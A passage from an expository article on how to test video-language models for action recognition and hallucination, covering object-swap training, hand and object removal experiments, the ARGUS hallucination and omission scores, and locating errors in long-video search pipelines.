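|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 40.3% | 56.1% | 46.6% | 80.6% |
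| GPT-4o | 41.4% | 50.9% | 45.2% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek | 40.8% | 50.6% | 44.2% | 52.7% |

With a new writer, LaViLa's gain shrinks from 34 points to about 9, while EgoVLP's shrinks from 16 to between 9 and 10. The training adjusted how LaViLa represents individual words but didn't change the part of EgoVLP that processes text. That may be why LaViLa adapted much more to LLaMA's word choice.

In another experiment, the team froze the part of EgoVLP that processes video and trained only the part that processes text. The share of clips for which the model got both the noun and the verb right rose from 30.2% to 60.2%, although it could not have learned to extract anything new from the footage. Its score for matching EPIC-KITCHENS clips with their narrations fell from 22.2 to 9.6. Xu and colleagues treat this as overfitting and did not adopt the method, but the result shows that a benchmark score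 can double without any improvement in vision.

The recommended training did teach the models something about actions. On ActionBench, which tests whether a model can tell an action from its opposite, such as picking up from putting down, LaViLa's score rose from 79.9% to 91.2%, close to the human score of 92.0%. Its score for choosing among 97 verbs also rose, from 11.7% to 16.1%, on clips from EPIC-KITCHENS, a collection it had not been trained on. The 9 points that remain when the writer changes are probably a fair estimate of what LaViLa learned about verbs, and most of the other 25 probably reflect LLaMA's wording.

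Anyone who trains a model on object swaps should therefore test it on replacements from a different source. Questions in which the noun changes but the right answer doesn't are also useful. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) reports that image models trained to reject altered captions also became more sensitive to changes that preserve the meaning, and that those trained on replaced words were the most sensitive to replacements of this kind. For the potato clip, a tester could ask "Did the person peel the spud?" A synonym would spoil an ordinary swapped question, where the expected answer is no. Here the correct answer is yes, and a model that has learned to reject unusual nouns will answer no.

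### How much of the action the object gives away

A model that picks the right verb may have inferred it from the object. In *Do Egocentric Video-Language Models Capture Both Hand- and Object-Centric Cues?*, Tateno, Stergiou and colleagues (2026) digitally removed either the hands or the handled object from EPIC-KITCHENS clips. Eighteen people then watched 96 clips, each in only one version. They were told the object's name and chose among ten verbs. The nine wrong verbs were ones that often go with that object.

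| Version of the clip | People | LaViLa | Tateno and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 73.6% | 52.1% | 56.2% |
| Hands removed | 70.5% | 34.4% | 44.8% |
| Object removed | 63.9% | 43.8% | 53.1% |

People could infer most actions from the object and hardly needed to see the hands. They named the object as their cue in 85% of their answers to those clips. But the object still moved and changed in these clips, and a potato losing its skin is good evidence of peeling. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people can guess an action just from knowing what the object is. Testing that would require another condition in which people get the object's name and no video.

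The two models in the table lost more accuracy without the hands than without the object. LLaVA-Video, which writes its answers, as the models in object-swap tests do, lost more without the object. Its accuracy was low throughout on the full set of 2,652 clips, with 97 verbs to choose from. It scored 26.9% on unedited clips, only slightly less without the hands (24.3%), and 21.0% without the object.

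On unedited clips, with the hands and the object both visible, people chose the annotated verb less than three quarters of the time, which Tateno and colleagues attribute to ambiguity in the verbs. Other verb tests may have the same problem. For example, some of the verb errors in EgoHOIBench may be disagreements about wording, although its false verbs were meant to be easier to reject.

To test whether a model recognizes peeling itself, a tester needs clips in which the object's state is misleading. For example, the person might rinse a potato that was peeled before the clip began. A model that infers the action from the bare potato will wrongly answer that the person peeled it. *HanDyVQA* (2025), a multiple-choice benchmark, has separate questions about the action, how the person performs it and how the object changes. Across all question types, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73% and people scored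 97%.

### When nobody asks about the carrot

A model may reject the carrot when asked about it and still mention one when describing the clip. *ARGUS* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues) reports that LLaVA-OneVision confirmed that a clip showed one chameleon and then described two. A yes/no question also tests only the object the tester thought of, so the model might correctly reject the carrot and invent an onion.

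*ARGUS* tests models on free-form descriptions of 500 videos, each of which also has a detailed human description averaging 477 words. GPT-4o judges whether the human description supports each of the model's sentences. The hallucination score rises with unsupported sentences and events in the wrong order. The omission score reverses the comparison to measure what the model left out. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest hallucination score of the 23 models, at 41%, and an omission score of about 60%.

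The 41% does not mean that 41% of its sentences were false. A true detail that the human writer left out counts as unsupported, and the formula itself tends to raise the score:

hallucination score = (unsupported sentences + order penalties) ÷ [n − d + 0.1 × d(d − 1) ÷ 2]

Here n is the number of sentences and d is the number of supported sentences about actions. Suppose a description has 20 sentences, of which 8 are unsupported, 8 describe actions correctly and in order, and 4 describe the scene correctly. The score is 8 ÷ (12 + 2.8) = 54%, although only 40% of the sentences are unsupported. The scores are more useful for comparing models than for measuring error rates.

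Models can also avoid hallucinations by saying little. A version of LLaVA-NeXT-Video trained on preferred answers had a hallucination score of 45%, compared with 59% for the version without that training. But its omission score was 85%, and Rawal and colleagues conclude that it answers cautiously. *Sink-Token-Aware Pruning for Fine-Grained Video Understanding in Efficient Video LLMs* (2026) includes a similar case. A method that discards 90% of the visual information before it reaches the language model lowered the hallucination score on *ARGUS* from 55.1% to 51.5%, but raised the omission score from 73.3% to 79.0%. Discarding this information would seem to have improved the model if only hallucinations were measured.

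Recent models still omit or misdescribe much of what happens in videos. In *EgoActionBench*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe what each hand does in first-person clips averaging 20 seconds. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 20 systems they compared, scored 63.3 out of 100 on verbs and 69.9 on objects, while people scored about 95 on both. An action the model never mentions scores zero, so these figures combine omissions with errors and are not hallucination rates. The median action lasted 0.6 seconds. GPT-6 Astra's average score across verbs, objects, tools and movements was 51.9 for actions shorter than half a second and 76.8 for those lasting at least five seconds.

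Free description can be tested by asking the model to describe each clip in a separate conversation, where the yes/no questions can't suggest a carrot. The tester should count every invented object and check whether the model mentions the potato. If it mentions neither vegetable, the description is no evidence that the model resists hallucination.

### Finding the step that failed

Some systems answer questions about long videos by searching for the relevant moment, extracting what it shows and then reasoning about the answer. A wrong yes to the carrot question could come from any of these steps, and the pair score doesn't show which.

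In *Beneath the Scores*, Gong, Sun and Liu (2026) located errors by replacing the output of one step and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. They used 2,522 questions about 227 videos. The median video lasts 26 minutes, and the part needed to answer a question lasts about 10 seconds. They tested two systems with a search step, EVA and VideoMind, and one without, Video-R1.

| Footage supplied | EVA | VideoMind | Video-R1 |
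|---|---|---|---|
| The right moment | 46.6% | 49.3% | 47.2% |
| The moment the system chose | 34.1% | 35.9% | – |
| The whole video | 27.0% | 34.8% | 33.3% |
| A random stretch of the same length | 29.0% | 31.4% | 30.6% |

Giving the systems the right moment instead of a random one raised accuracy by about 17 points. Their own searches achieved only about a quarter of that gain. A stretch eight times as long as necessary worked almost as well if it included the right moment, so the search did not have to be precise.

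Gong and colleagues conclude that search is the main source of error, with about four times the effect of damaging the footage within the right moment. That ratio depends on how much of the footage they damaged. They compared a completely wrong stretch with a correct one that had half of its frames removed or replaced. Replacing all of the frames with footage from elsewhere would amount to supplying a wrong stretch. Even with the right ten seconds, the systems failed more than half of the questions, so better search alone would not make them reliable.

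Removing three quarters of the frames from the right moment had little effect on accuracy, but replacing them with frames from elsewhere in the same video clearly lowered it. In a long cooking video, a search for the carrot might similarly return misleading footage of someone slicing carrots, which a later step could wrongly treat as evidence of peeling.

These results concern wrong answers in general, many of which are not hallucinations. In a separate analysis of 900 answers, an automatic checker found insufficient support in the video for 42% to 65% of the correct answers, depending on the system. The checker may have missed some support because it checks only sampled frames. On the 2,522 questions about long videos, it flagged nearly every answer as hallucinated, whether or not the system had received the right moment of the video.

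The same method needs a small change for object swaps, because the video has no moment that shows the swapped action. The tester can give the system the part of the video where the person peels the potato. If the system no longer says that the person peels a carrot, the search step probably caused the error. If the error remains, the tester can replace the extracted description with a correct one, such as "the person peels a potato and nothing else". A system that still answers yes to the carrot question has failed at reasoning. The tester should also check that the part the system chose includes the peeling, since a system that looked only at ten seconds of boiling water can still correctly answer no.
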